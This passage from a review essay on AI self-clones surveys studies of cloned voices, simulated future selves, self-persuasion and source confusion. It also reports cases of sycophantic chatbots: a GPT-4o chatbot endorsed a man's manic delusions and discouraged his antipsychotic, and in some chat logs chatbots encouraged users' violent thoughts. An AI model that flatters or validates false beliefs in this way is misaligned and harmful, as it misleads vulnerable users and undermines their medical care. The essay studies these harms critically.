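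The cleanest test of a cloned voice is in *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program for people practising English. (This is a different Park from the one behind the interview-based simulations, but the project shares a researcher with the British Columbia experiment.) A learner ordering coffee might say, "I want one hot latte... medium size". The program rephrases this in the learner's voice as "Can I have a medium hot latte?", and an AI barista answers the improved version. The aim is to let learners hear themselves as the fluent speakers they would like to become.

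Twenty South Korean adults tried three versions in random order during a session of about an hour. One version corrected their mistakes in writing, another rephrased their sentences in a neutral synthetic voice, and the third rephrased them in a clone of their own voice. The last two versions differed only in the voice, so comparing them could show the effect of the cloned voice.

Using the learner's own voice instead of a neutral one made almost no detectable difference. Emotional engagement averaged 4.03 out of 6 with written corrections, 4.77 with the neutral voice and 4.83 with the learner's own voice. Both forms of rephrasing were significantly better than written corrections, which one learner found hurtful, but the difference between the voices was tiny and not significant (p = 0.64). Mental effort and participation didn't differ significantly between any of the versions. Park and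 colleagues nevertheless conclude that the learner's own voice strengthened the effect, partly because participants said in interviews that it was motivating. Twenty people are too few to rule out a small benefit, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's English improved.

Making the cloned voice more fluent could also make it sound less like the learner. In an early prototype, the researchers generated speech in a native speaker's voice and converted it to the learner's. Learners often found the result "too fluent" to recognise as their own.

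### Four weeks with a fitter version of yourself

The longest trial, *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested two kinds of idealised self for encouraging exercise, neither of which could hold a conversation. For the video version, a program put the participant's face on the body of a fitter person doing the exercise well. For the audio version, GPT-4o wrote a daily encouraging message based on the participant's mood and goals, and a clone of their voice read it out.

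In the first study, 28 people did crunches and wall-sits (sitting against a wall without a chair) to exhaustion every day for a week. Nine watched the videos before exercising, ten heard the audio and nine had only neutral instructions. The researchers assigned people to groups according to their physical condition and measured each person's progress against their first day.

Participants in all groups tended to improve with practice. By the end of the week, crunches had risen by an estimated 40% or so in the control group and about 102% in the video group. The video group also led on wall-sits, but not significantly. The audio group had no reliable lead on crunches and was behind the control group on wall-sits, though not significantly. Several people thought the cloned voice sounded funny, distracting or unlike them.

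The researchers dropped the audio version and ran a four-week study with 31 people, 18 of whom had been in the first study. Participants exercised at home and sent in recordings. In the final week, the video group was still about 31 percentage points ahead on wall-sits and 28 points ahead on crunches, and both leads were significant. But its faster rate of improvement faded after about two weeks, and by the end both groups were improving at roughly the same pace.

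Enjoyment in the video group peaked around days five to seven and then fell towards the control group's level. One man said he lost interest because the videos were so repetitive. Participants' confidence that they could exercise held up better. He et al. think the novelty wore off, but that people had by then adopted the fitter self as their own standard. This fits the interviews, in which one participant said of the video, "it feels like this is a body that I can achieve through training".

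Only 15 people were still taking part on the last day, so any estimate for the final week is uncertain. In the control group, those who stayed had started out more motivated than those who left, so dropout may have made the video group's lead look smaller than it was.

A more serious problem is that no group watched a daily video of a stranger doing crunches. The control group's instructions included neither a demonstration nor the participant's face, and watching anyone do crunches well every day could improve performance. The study is good evidence that the videos helped for several weeks, but it doesn't show that people needed to see themselves in them.

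### Mirroring and lasting change

A self-clone that reliably made people feel better might still not change them the way good therapy sometimes does. In *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026) distinguish between feeling heard, short-term symptom relief, and lasting change in how people experience themselves and others. They argue that chatbots in general mostly provide the first two, through a process they call structured mirroring.

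Mahat-Shamir and colleagues give the example of a user who feels overwhelmed by their mother's decline. The chatbot replies that this sounds heavy and painful. It suggests that the user is worried about her and also afraid of what her decline means for them, then asks which part they would like to explore. The user may well feel calmer and think more clearly, but according to Mahat-Shamir and colleagues, the chatbot has only organised what the user brought to it. A therapist is a separate person who can notice something the client can't see from the inside. The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin called this outsider's advantage a "surplus of seeing".

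The argument seems to apply even more strongly to self-clones, though it wasn't made about them. An ordinary chatbot speaks as someone other than the user, while the British Columbia clones had instructions to imitate the user, which is close to asking them to act as a mirror.

I think the argument goes too far if it means that people can get a new perspective only from another mind. In the virtual-reality experiment described earlier, people who advised themselves in Freud's body were more likely to report new ideas than those who listened to a scripted Freud. Clients who play every part in chairwork sometimes surprise themselves too, although a therapist is usually there to guide them. A self-clone also adds ideas from the model's training data, and some of these will be new to the user, though they may not be good.

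The claim that lasting change requires an encounter between two conscious people could be a definition or a prediction. If it is a definition, no trial of a chatbot could count against it, but it also can't be used to predict whether chatbot users will be better off in a year. If it is a prediction that their improvements will fade or stay superficial, researchers can test it. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues recommend following people over time and asking about their relationships and how they understand themselves, as well as their symptoms. None of the self-clone trials has done this. The best evidence that an idealised self has a lasting effect currently comes from four weeks of exercise, consisting of crunches and wall-sits.

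The usual reply is that modest support is still worth having if it is cheap and easy to get. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that therapy with a human often doesn't transform people, that many therapies aim only to reduce symptoms, and that long waiting lists leave some people with no realistic alternative to a chatbot. They see a place for chatbots when distress is mild or moderate, but suggest that users need more help if their distress keeps growing or they increasingly rely on the chatbot without functioning better.

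Trials of chatbots in general also suggest modest benefits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combines trials with adolescents and young adults. Across seven trials, chatbots improved life satisfaction and well-being by 0.12 standard deviations, which would put the average chatbot user ahead of about 55% of the control group. This benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out two influential studies. The effect on negative thoughts about oneself and one's appearance was about twice as large, at 0.25, but the comparison groups for that outcome had received no active treatment.

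The benefits may also be temporary. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, finds some short-term improvements in well-being from exercises delivered by AI. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a small 2026 trial, notes that it, like most studies, measured only short-term outcomes, and that longer studies are needed to rule out novelty effects.

Even a small benefit can justify a ten-minute conversation that costs almost nothing, particularly for somebody who would otherwise get no help, but most people who could use a self-clone could get that conversation from an ordinary supportive chatbot. A self-clone therefore has to be enough better to justify the personal material it needs and the risks of imitating its user. So far, the main measured advantage over a generic chatbot is that people feel closer to their future selves right after talking to a self-clone.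 In the British Columbia experiment, Sam was given only people's names and kept them at least as engaged as the clones did.

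## How a simulated self changes its user's beliefs and decisions

A self-clone could change what its user believes or decides even if it does little for their mood. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people can talk themselves into opinions. In this process, called self-persuasion, a person's beliefs or intentions change because of arguments they produce or take to be their own. A self-clone's arguments come from a model, so they can cause self-persuasion only if the user takes them as their own.

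### Talking yourself into an opinion

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks defending assigned positions while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the assigned position than the listeners' did. In a follow-up, students who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than students who read a prepared one aloud.

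Expecting to argue for a position may be enough to change someone's opinion, even before they make the argument. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would write essays for one side of a debate about whether college education should be general or specialised. The students first judged ten arguments. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers from each side. When the students gave their final opinions, before writing any essays, those assigned to argue for specialised education averaged 12.0 on a 20-point scale of support for it, compared with 9.4 for those assigned to the other side.

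Greenwald concluded that arguing for a position may persuade people largely because it gets them to consider the other side fairly. The paper also lists five explanations from earlier research. All five concern people who make the arguments themselves, so the right-hand column below is an inference about what would happen if a self-clone made them instead.

| Why arguing for a position might persuade you | Would it still work if a clone wrote the arguments? |
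| --- | --- |
| You notice and remember the arguments for that side | Partly, because you still read them |
| You search your mind for points in its favour | No, because the model does the searching |
| You trust arguments that come from yourself | Only if you take the clone's words as yours |
| You pick arguments that fit your other beliefs | Perhaps, if the clone has enough material about you |
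| You want to justify the effort or what you said | Probably not, because you said nothing and made little effort |

So the evidence on self-persuasion doesn't automatically apply to self-clones. The findings aren't consistent even for people. *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* found no relation between how much people improvised in a speech and how much their attitudes changed.

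In 1996, Michaela Wänke and colleagues found that people who came up with three arguments for a position moved towards it more than people who came up with seven. This is likely because people find it hard to think of seven arguments and take the difficulty as a sign that their case is weak. A self-clone can write seven arguments as easily as three, so its user would miss that sign.

People can also mistake an opinion for their own and then defend it. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most of the time people didn't notice, and explained why they had picked it. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, from the same research group, later altered people's answers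 to a political survey. Participants corrected only about half of the false answers. Their opinions moved towards the false answers and the change was still present a week later, particularly if they had given reasons for those answers.

The Swedish experiments give the strongest reason to worry about self-clones, because people were persuaded by a false report of what they themselves thought. A clone that writes "we've never really wanted children" makes a similar report. But the people in the experiments believed they were looking at their own answers, whereas a self-clone's user normally knows that a model wrote the sentence.

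Sounding or looking like someone may itself influence them. In 2016, Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues altered people's voices to sound happier or sadder to them as they read a story aloud. Most didn't notice, and their mood tended to shift to match. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues blended voters' photographs with politicians' faces and found that people warmed to unfamiliar candidates who resembled them. Related results have been harder to reproduce. Bailenson and Nick Yee reported in 2005 that a virtual character was more persuasive if it copied the listener's head movements after a short delay, but when Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton tested similar mimicry in 2016, it had little or no effect on trust and rapport. These studies also used covert changes, while a cloned voice is obvious to the person who recorded it.

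### Meeting the person who took the other job

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether simulated future selves affect real decisions in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*. The team, which shares members with the *Future You* team, asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they faced in the coming year and the two options they were considering. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving. One was between medical school and trading currencies full time.

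Participants said which option they favoured, answered questions about their lives and goals, and supplied a photograph and a voice recording. Software aged the face in the photograph by 30 years, animated it and added a clone of the participant's voice. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote memories for an older self who had taken a particular option. The model then spoke as that older self.

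One group met the self who had chosen option A, another met the self who had chosen option B, and a third met both. A fourth group also met a self who had chosen an option C that the system invented. For example, someone choosing between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a passion for teaching might meet a professor of bioengineering. The conversations took about seven to ten minutes in total. The control group thought about the decision in their usual way and clicked a button when they were ready to continue.

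Afterwards, everyone said again which option they favoured. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the future selves had no effect. A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction, while a two-sided test counts differences in both. The counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last two columns are recalculated from the counts:

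| Change | After meeting future selves | Control group | Published p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved to A after meeting the self who chose A | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) | 0.068 | 0.165 | 0.31 |
| Moved to B after meeting the self who chose B | 6 of 39 (15.4%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.11 |
| Switched to A or B after meeting both | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 4 of 37 (10.8%) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
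| Chose the invented option C | 8 of 40 (20.0%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

(The paper puts the control group's moves to B at 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. One person in 37 fits the total of four switchers. If it was two people, the p-values in the second row rise to about 0.15 and 0.26.)

The published p-values for the last two rows appear to be one-sided, but both results stay below the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test. The published p-values for the single future selves don't follow from the counts. Even a one-sided test gives 0.165 for option A, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six.

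This undermines the paper's claim of directional persuasion, the idea that meeting one future self moves people towards the option that self chose. The results from the group that met both selves also cast doubt on it. People were about as likely to move to A after meeting both selves (8 of 38) as after meeting only the one who had chosen A (7 of 38), and about as likely to move to B after meeting both (5 of 38) as after meeting only the one who had chosen B (6 of 39). If each future self moved people towards its own option, it should have had more effect when people met it alone. The groups are too small to rule out some directional persuasion, but the results fit better with the idea that talking to any future self makes people more willing to change their minds.

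Participants might also have changed their minds after any long enough conversation. The groups that met future selves spent at least seven minutes talking about their decision, while the controls could click the button as soon as they liked. No group discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot. The researchers also designed each future self to describe the best realistic version of its path, so the future selves weren't neutral.

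The result for option C is statistically stronger but less surprising, because people in the control group could choose a third path only if they thought of one themselves. The experiment shows that some people will take up a new suggestion based on their goals, but not that the suggestion worked better because it came from an older version of themselves. A careers adviser with a list of options might have done as well.

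The experiment also measured preferences rather than actions. People who switched tended to report weaker intentions to follow through. Future self-continuity rose in all five groups, including the controls, with no significant difference between groups. Participants valued the future selves' reasoning and sense of purpose more than their realistic appearance, so the aged face and cloned voice may not have mattered much.

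Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a careers service with paying partners could show users vivid future selves only for the partners' jobs. The warning is sensible, but their experiment provides only weak evidence that this tactic would influence users' choices.

### How much a clone's agreement is worth

A self-clone could also strengthen a belief its user already holds. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that a friend is avoiding you. You ask three people who know you both, and all three say yes. They formed their opinions independently, and each is right 70% of the time.

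You start with odds of 1 to 1 that your friend is avoiding you. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says yes in 70% of cases where your friend is avoiding you and in 30% of cases where they aren't, so each yes multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. Three yeses multiply the odds by 12.7, for a probability of about 93%.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a friend is avoiding you, and you ask your self-clone three times whether they are. If the clone repeats whatever you suspect, it will say yes whether or not your friend is avoiding you, so each yes leaves the odds unchanged. You should still think the chance is 50%, however fluently the clone argues.

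A more realistic clone might have some independent information, such as old messages in which you misread people. Suppose it agrees with you 95% of the time when you are right and 90% of the time when you are wrong. Each yes multiplies the odds that you are right by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. If you start at 50%, three yeses raise the probability to about 54%, or less if the later replies just repeat the first.

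Treating the clone's agreement as new evidence counts your suspicion twice, because that agreement reflects the suspicion you put into the clone. If you gave the clone's agreement the weight you would give the three advisers', you'd be 93% sure when you should be 54% sure.

People seem to make this kind of mistake with ordinary chatbots. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each round, participants stated their guess and how confident they were, then received another sequence from a chatbot.

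Some chatbots chose examples that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12. Others took sequences from a list of random even numbers. The table shows three of the five versions:

| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
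| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbots gave no false information, since every example satisfied the true rule. But examples chosen to fit a guess can't reveal that the guess is too narrow. Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such examples bring nobody closer to the truth. If people pick their guesses in proportion to how plausible they find them and then receive examples generated from those guesses, their beliefs on average stay where they started, but each person becomes surer of whatever they guessed.

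The experiment used a low-stakes number puzzle, which is very different from a belief about a friend. The people who saw random sequences were also the most likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating. Still, the experiment is a clear example of how a chatbot can confirm people's guesses without giving them new information, and an unmodified chatbot did about as badly as one built to confirm those guesses.

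### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

The same mistake can grow over a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she begins at 50%. Each round has four steps:

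1. She states an opinion, which she picks in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. If it is being impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
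4. She updates her beliefs, and the next round begins.

The chatbot's rate of sycophancy is the share of rounds in which it picks the flattering reply. The researchers tried rates from 0 to 100% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, so each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. She passes 99% confidence once she has heard twelve more reports that vaccines are dangerous than reports that they are not, because 1.5 to the twelfth power is about 130. An early report that vaccines are dangerous makes her more likely to voice that opinion in the next round, which makes another such report more likely. If she first moves toward the opposite view,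 the same process makes her confident of the truth.

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. Even a 10% sycophancy rate made them significantly more common, and at 100%, half of the conversations ended in one. A chatbot that made up random evidence instead of flattering evidence caused fewer spirals at every rate, because the evidence it made up didn't depend on the user's opinions.

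This user is called "ideal" because her arithmetic is perfect, but she is wrong about the chatbot. Two other versions of the model test more obvious remedies.

The first remedy makes the chatbot tell the truth but lets it choose which of two true pieces of evidence to report. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one piece supports her is 1 − (3/5 × 3/5), or 64%. An impartial chatbot would give her such a report only 40% of the time. So a truthful chatbot can still push her further in the wrong direction by choosing what to mention. Truthfulness made spirals less common, because she gets support more often (84% of the time) if she says vaccines are safe, but it did not prevent them.

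The second remedy is to tell the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She doesn't know how often it flatters her, so she has to estimate this from its replies while also working out whether vaccines are safe. These tasks interfere with each other because a long run of agreement could mean that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right. At high rates of sycophancy, she notices the pattern and stops learning from the chatbot. At rates between 10% and 50%, spirals are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

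Combining the two remedies also left some extra risk. An informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true evidence than to one that made evidence up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

However, the informed user does quite well. If her picture of the chatbot is right and she starts at even odds, a standard theorem about probability implies that she can become 99% sure of something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. The rate can be higher for some chatbots. One in 99 would still be a serious problem for a product with a billion users, and Chandra and colleagues make the same point about small risks in general. But most of the danger in the model comes from users who trust the chatbot too much.

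The model makes several other assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers, and the user knows how reliable each kind of evidence is.
- The chatbot is her only source of evidence, so she never asks a doctor or a friend.
- The rate of sycophancy stays the same throughout.
- She keeps talking for all 100 rounds.

The researchers chose the numbers arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them. They call the ideal user an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this holds only if people can do no more than the model allows. A real person may be much worse at probability and still do better, because they can close the app and talk to someone else.

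### Flattery and imitation

Part of this also applies to self-clones. The spiral requires that replies depend on what the user already thinks and that the user treat them as independent evidence. A mirror persona easily meets the first condition, because a faithful copy shares the user's mistakes even if it isn't at all sycophantic. Making a mirror persona more faithful could therefore make it more likely to echo a false belief, the opposite of the effect that more honesty should have on an ordinary chatbot.

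A faithful copy may also err in a different direction from a sycophantic chatbot. When a user is self-critical, the chatbot will probably tell them they are wonderful, while the copy might agree that they are useless. Chandra and colleagues mention a human parallel called co-rumination, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed.

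It is less clear whether self-clones meet the second condition. Someone who knows they are talking to a copy of themselves might sensibly give its agreement no weight, or they might treat it as their own considered judgement or as a report from a future self who knows how things turned out. Nobody has measured how much weight people give to a self-clone's agreement compared with a chatbot's or a friend's. An experiment could test this by having all three give the same reply and asking people how confident they were before and after.

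### Reports of chatbots and delusions

The most alarming evidence about feedback between people and chatbots comes from psychiatry. None of the cases below involved a system built as a self-clone, and some provide better evidence about causes than others.

The most detailed account is a case report by Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He came to believe his brain had been perfected. The chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that he was expanding rather than broken.

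The chatbot also gave some sound advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he initially refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. He recovered over the following weeks and later said that he had begun to trust the AI and had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

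The transcript shows that the chatbot endorsed his delusions and contradicted his doctors, but not that he would have been well without the chatbot. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and think the drugs are the more likely cause. When he stopped using ChatGPT, he also slept, took medication and stayed off drugs, so his recovery doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed to his delusions.

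Other case reports also leave the chatbot's role unclear. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He came to spend most evenings alone with an AI, but the report describes this after his diagnosis and six weeks of treatment with limited improvement, so the chatbot may have maintained his illness rather than started it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever and hadn't slept for a week, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical cause.

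*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases. But the study included only people who reported harm, and it left out logs that didn't appear to show delusions, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots are any less sycophantic with other users.

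Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, come closer to testing a cause. They describe a loop, which they call a "single-person echo chamber", in which the chatbot adapts to the user's beliefs and the user takes its replies as outside confirmation. In 300 simulated conversations, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because the researchers controlled how paranoid each side was at the start, this is causal evidence about language models, but not about people. They acknowledge that many aspects of their account are speculative and that they don't know how common such loops are.

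*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on so-called AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented cases. Evidence from patients will be hard to get, because an experiment expected to worsen their delusions would be unethical. So many people use chatbots that some will become psychotic by coincidence while using them. The evidence suggests that chatbots sometimes reinforce existing delusions, but nobody yet knows how often they cause them.

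### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Experiments with ordinary users are more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic.

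The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the chatbot to drive users apart. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the effect but didn't push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

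Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from the chatbot while allowing for its usual level of flattery, as you might with an over-enthusiastic friend. This fits their other findings that advice improved accuracy on questions with a right answer and that less frequent users of AI converged less. It also suggests a limit to the comparison with self-clones, because a sycophantic chatbot can still raise facts and objections that its user hadn't considered, whereas a mirror persona that stuck closely to its user's views would have fewer to offer.

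Other research finds more harm, partly because it addresses a different question. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies in which 1,604 people read about or discussed personal conflicts. According to Batista and Griffiths, sycophantic AI left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an AI designed not to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without an AI. Someone thinking about a quarrel alone might also have concluded that they were right.

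A designer can also instruct a clone to disagree. In the work mock-up described earlier, the clone offered another explanation for a manager's silence. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, because affirming people and challenging them may have separate effects. A trial comparing disagreeing and agreeing self-clones would likewise need a neutral one to show whether disagreement had helped or agreement had done harm.

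Hearing an AI disagree with advice seems to make people less likely to be persuaded by it. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them. For three-quarters of them, a second AI joined as a fellow listener. If the second AI accepted the advice, people's attitudes changed more, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand. If it resisted, their attitudes changed less than they did with no second AI. A self-clone could play either role, so it could protect a user from a bad idea or help an advertiser sell one. The second AI in the study was a friendly stranger, and nobody has tested whether a copy of the user would have more influence.

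People may also give themselves better advice when they have some distance from the problem. In a 2014 experiment by Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross, people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, but the gap disappeared when they thought about their own case from an outsider's viewpoint. The virtual-reality conversations with Freud rely on a similar change of viewpoint. A simulated future self might also provide one, though people in the experiment did the reasoning themselves.

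Knowing a lot about someone may not make an AI much more persuasive. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion, while filling the replies with factual claims had a considerably larger effect. A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in the same year found a larger benefit from tailoring. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person it was debating. In both studies, the AI discussed public issues and didn't claim to be the user or advise on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a partner or a job.

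## How users can confuse the simulation with themselves

Someone who takes an idea from their self-clone may later remember it as their own, or see it as a discovery about who they really are. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people relate to AI, argues that personalised systems blur the boundary between what users express and what the system generates. "Identity confusion", as writers on self-clones often call this, covers several problems that can occur separately.

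Suppose Nadia, a nurse, chats with a self-clone that draws on her old diaries. One evening it writes, "We only went into nursing to please Dad." At least five things could go wrong, and the evidence for them differs a lot:

| Problem | What might happen to Nadia | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting who thought of something | She remembers the idea about her father as her own | Measured, but with ordinary AI tools |
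| Treating the clone as an authority on her true self | She accepts the idea because it seems to come from within | Predictions by researchers and clinicians |
| Acting like the clone | She copies its calmer way of talking | Predictions by users, mostly about imagined clones |
| Feeling divided or replaced | She feels that it makes a better Nadia than she does | Reactions to imagined clones, and a few reports from people who use AI to write messages |
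| Preferring the clone to other people | She stops phoning her sister | Predictions by clinicians and researchers |

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Source confusion means misremembering who produced a thought or statement, for example taking a model's sentence for your own. A related problem is misremembering what happened. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), people who saw AI-edited versions of photographs later reported an average of 3.8 false memories of the originals, out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 for people who saw only unedited photographs. The average rose to 4.6 when an AI had also turned the edited photographs into videos.

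A self-clone mostly produces sentences, so a later experiment on text is more relevant. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) gave 184 adults eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five short ideas for each problem, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They produced half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and the rest with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and tried to remember whether they had used the chatbot for the idea and for the wording.

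| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Participant alone | With the chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With the chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| With the chatbot | With the chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

(The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.)

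People did worst when the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence themselves. They nearly always remembered working on the sentence, but they were right about whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time. They usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own, which forgetting alone doesn't explain, since guessing would have given 50%. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

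The test itself may partly explain this. Participants saw only the sentence, so if it sounded like them, they could easily conclude that the idea was theirs too. More than half said they had relied on clues such as tone, grammar and length, which would be less useful with a self-clone that copies its user's style. On the other hand, Nadia might remember a startling remark about her father better than an idea about plastic, and she can check the chat log.

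If Nadia writes about the remark in her diary, she will be in much the same position as the participants who did worst. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this can happen with ordinary writing assistants. People accepted an AI's suggestion, edited it to sound like themselves and connected it to their own experience, but often kept the AI's framing of the issue. Nadia might add that her father was ill the year she applied, a real memory that would now support an explanation a model suggested.

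Studies of whether people feel that AI text is theirs have mixed results. In the two studies in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), with 30 and 96 participants, people didn't consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text but tended not to say publicly that an AI had written it. Personalising the text didn't change this. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that matching suggestions to a sample of the writer's style raised their rating of ownership by about 0.43 points and the share of AI text they used by about five percentage points. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermined ownership in writing. However, how people feel about a text as they write it doesn't reliably predict what they'll remember. Zindulka and colleagues' participants knew when they were using a chatbot, but a week later many couldn't remember when they had used it.

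### Taking the clone's word for who you are

Nadia could remember who wrote the sentence about her father and still give it too much weight. Shirvani and colleagues warn that people may treat a self-clone's replies as "privileged self-knowledge" because the clone speaks as them and draws on their past. Their interviews couldn't test this because nobody had used a working clone.

The danger probably depends on what the clone is talking about. In the social media study by Liu and colleagues, one person asked a chatbot clone of a friend for the worst film it had ever watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The person knew the friend had never seen it and trusted the clone less afterwards. Nadia would catch a mistake like that immediately, but she can't check an explanation of why she chose nursing in the same way. People are often unsure of their own motives, and the Swedish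 experiments on choice blindness suggest they can sincerely explain choices they never made.

A clone can also repeat a user's mistaken beliefs about themselves. One clinician in the 2026 interviews gave the example of people who call themselves narcissistic because a partner once criticised them. If one of them builds a clone from their journals, it may describe them as narcissistic too. The user could easily take this for a second opinion, even though the clone is repeating the partner's accusation.

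### Acting more like the clone

Most of the evidence that people might imitate their clones comes from Liu and colleagues. They interviewed 14 people as potential owners of a social media clone, then built working chatbots for six owners, each from 100 messages the owner supplied. Three friends of each owner chatted with that owner's chatbot for five minutes, and the owners read the logs.

Participants had two reasons for wanting to behave more like a clone. Some thought they could learn from one that handled conversations well. One owner called this "a bit of a challenge to your own personality", but thought copying only traits they already wanted to improve would be closer to personal growth. Others would want to seem consistent to friends who had talked to the clone. One of them wondered whether they would still be themselves or would be imitating the clone to seem "more streamlined".

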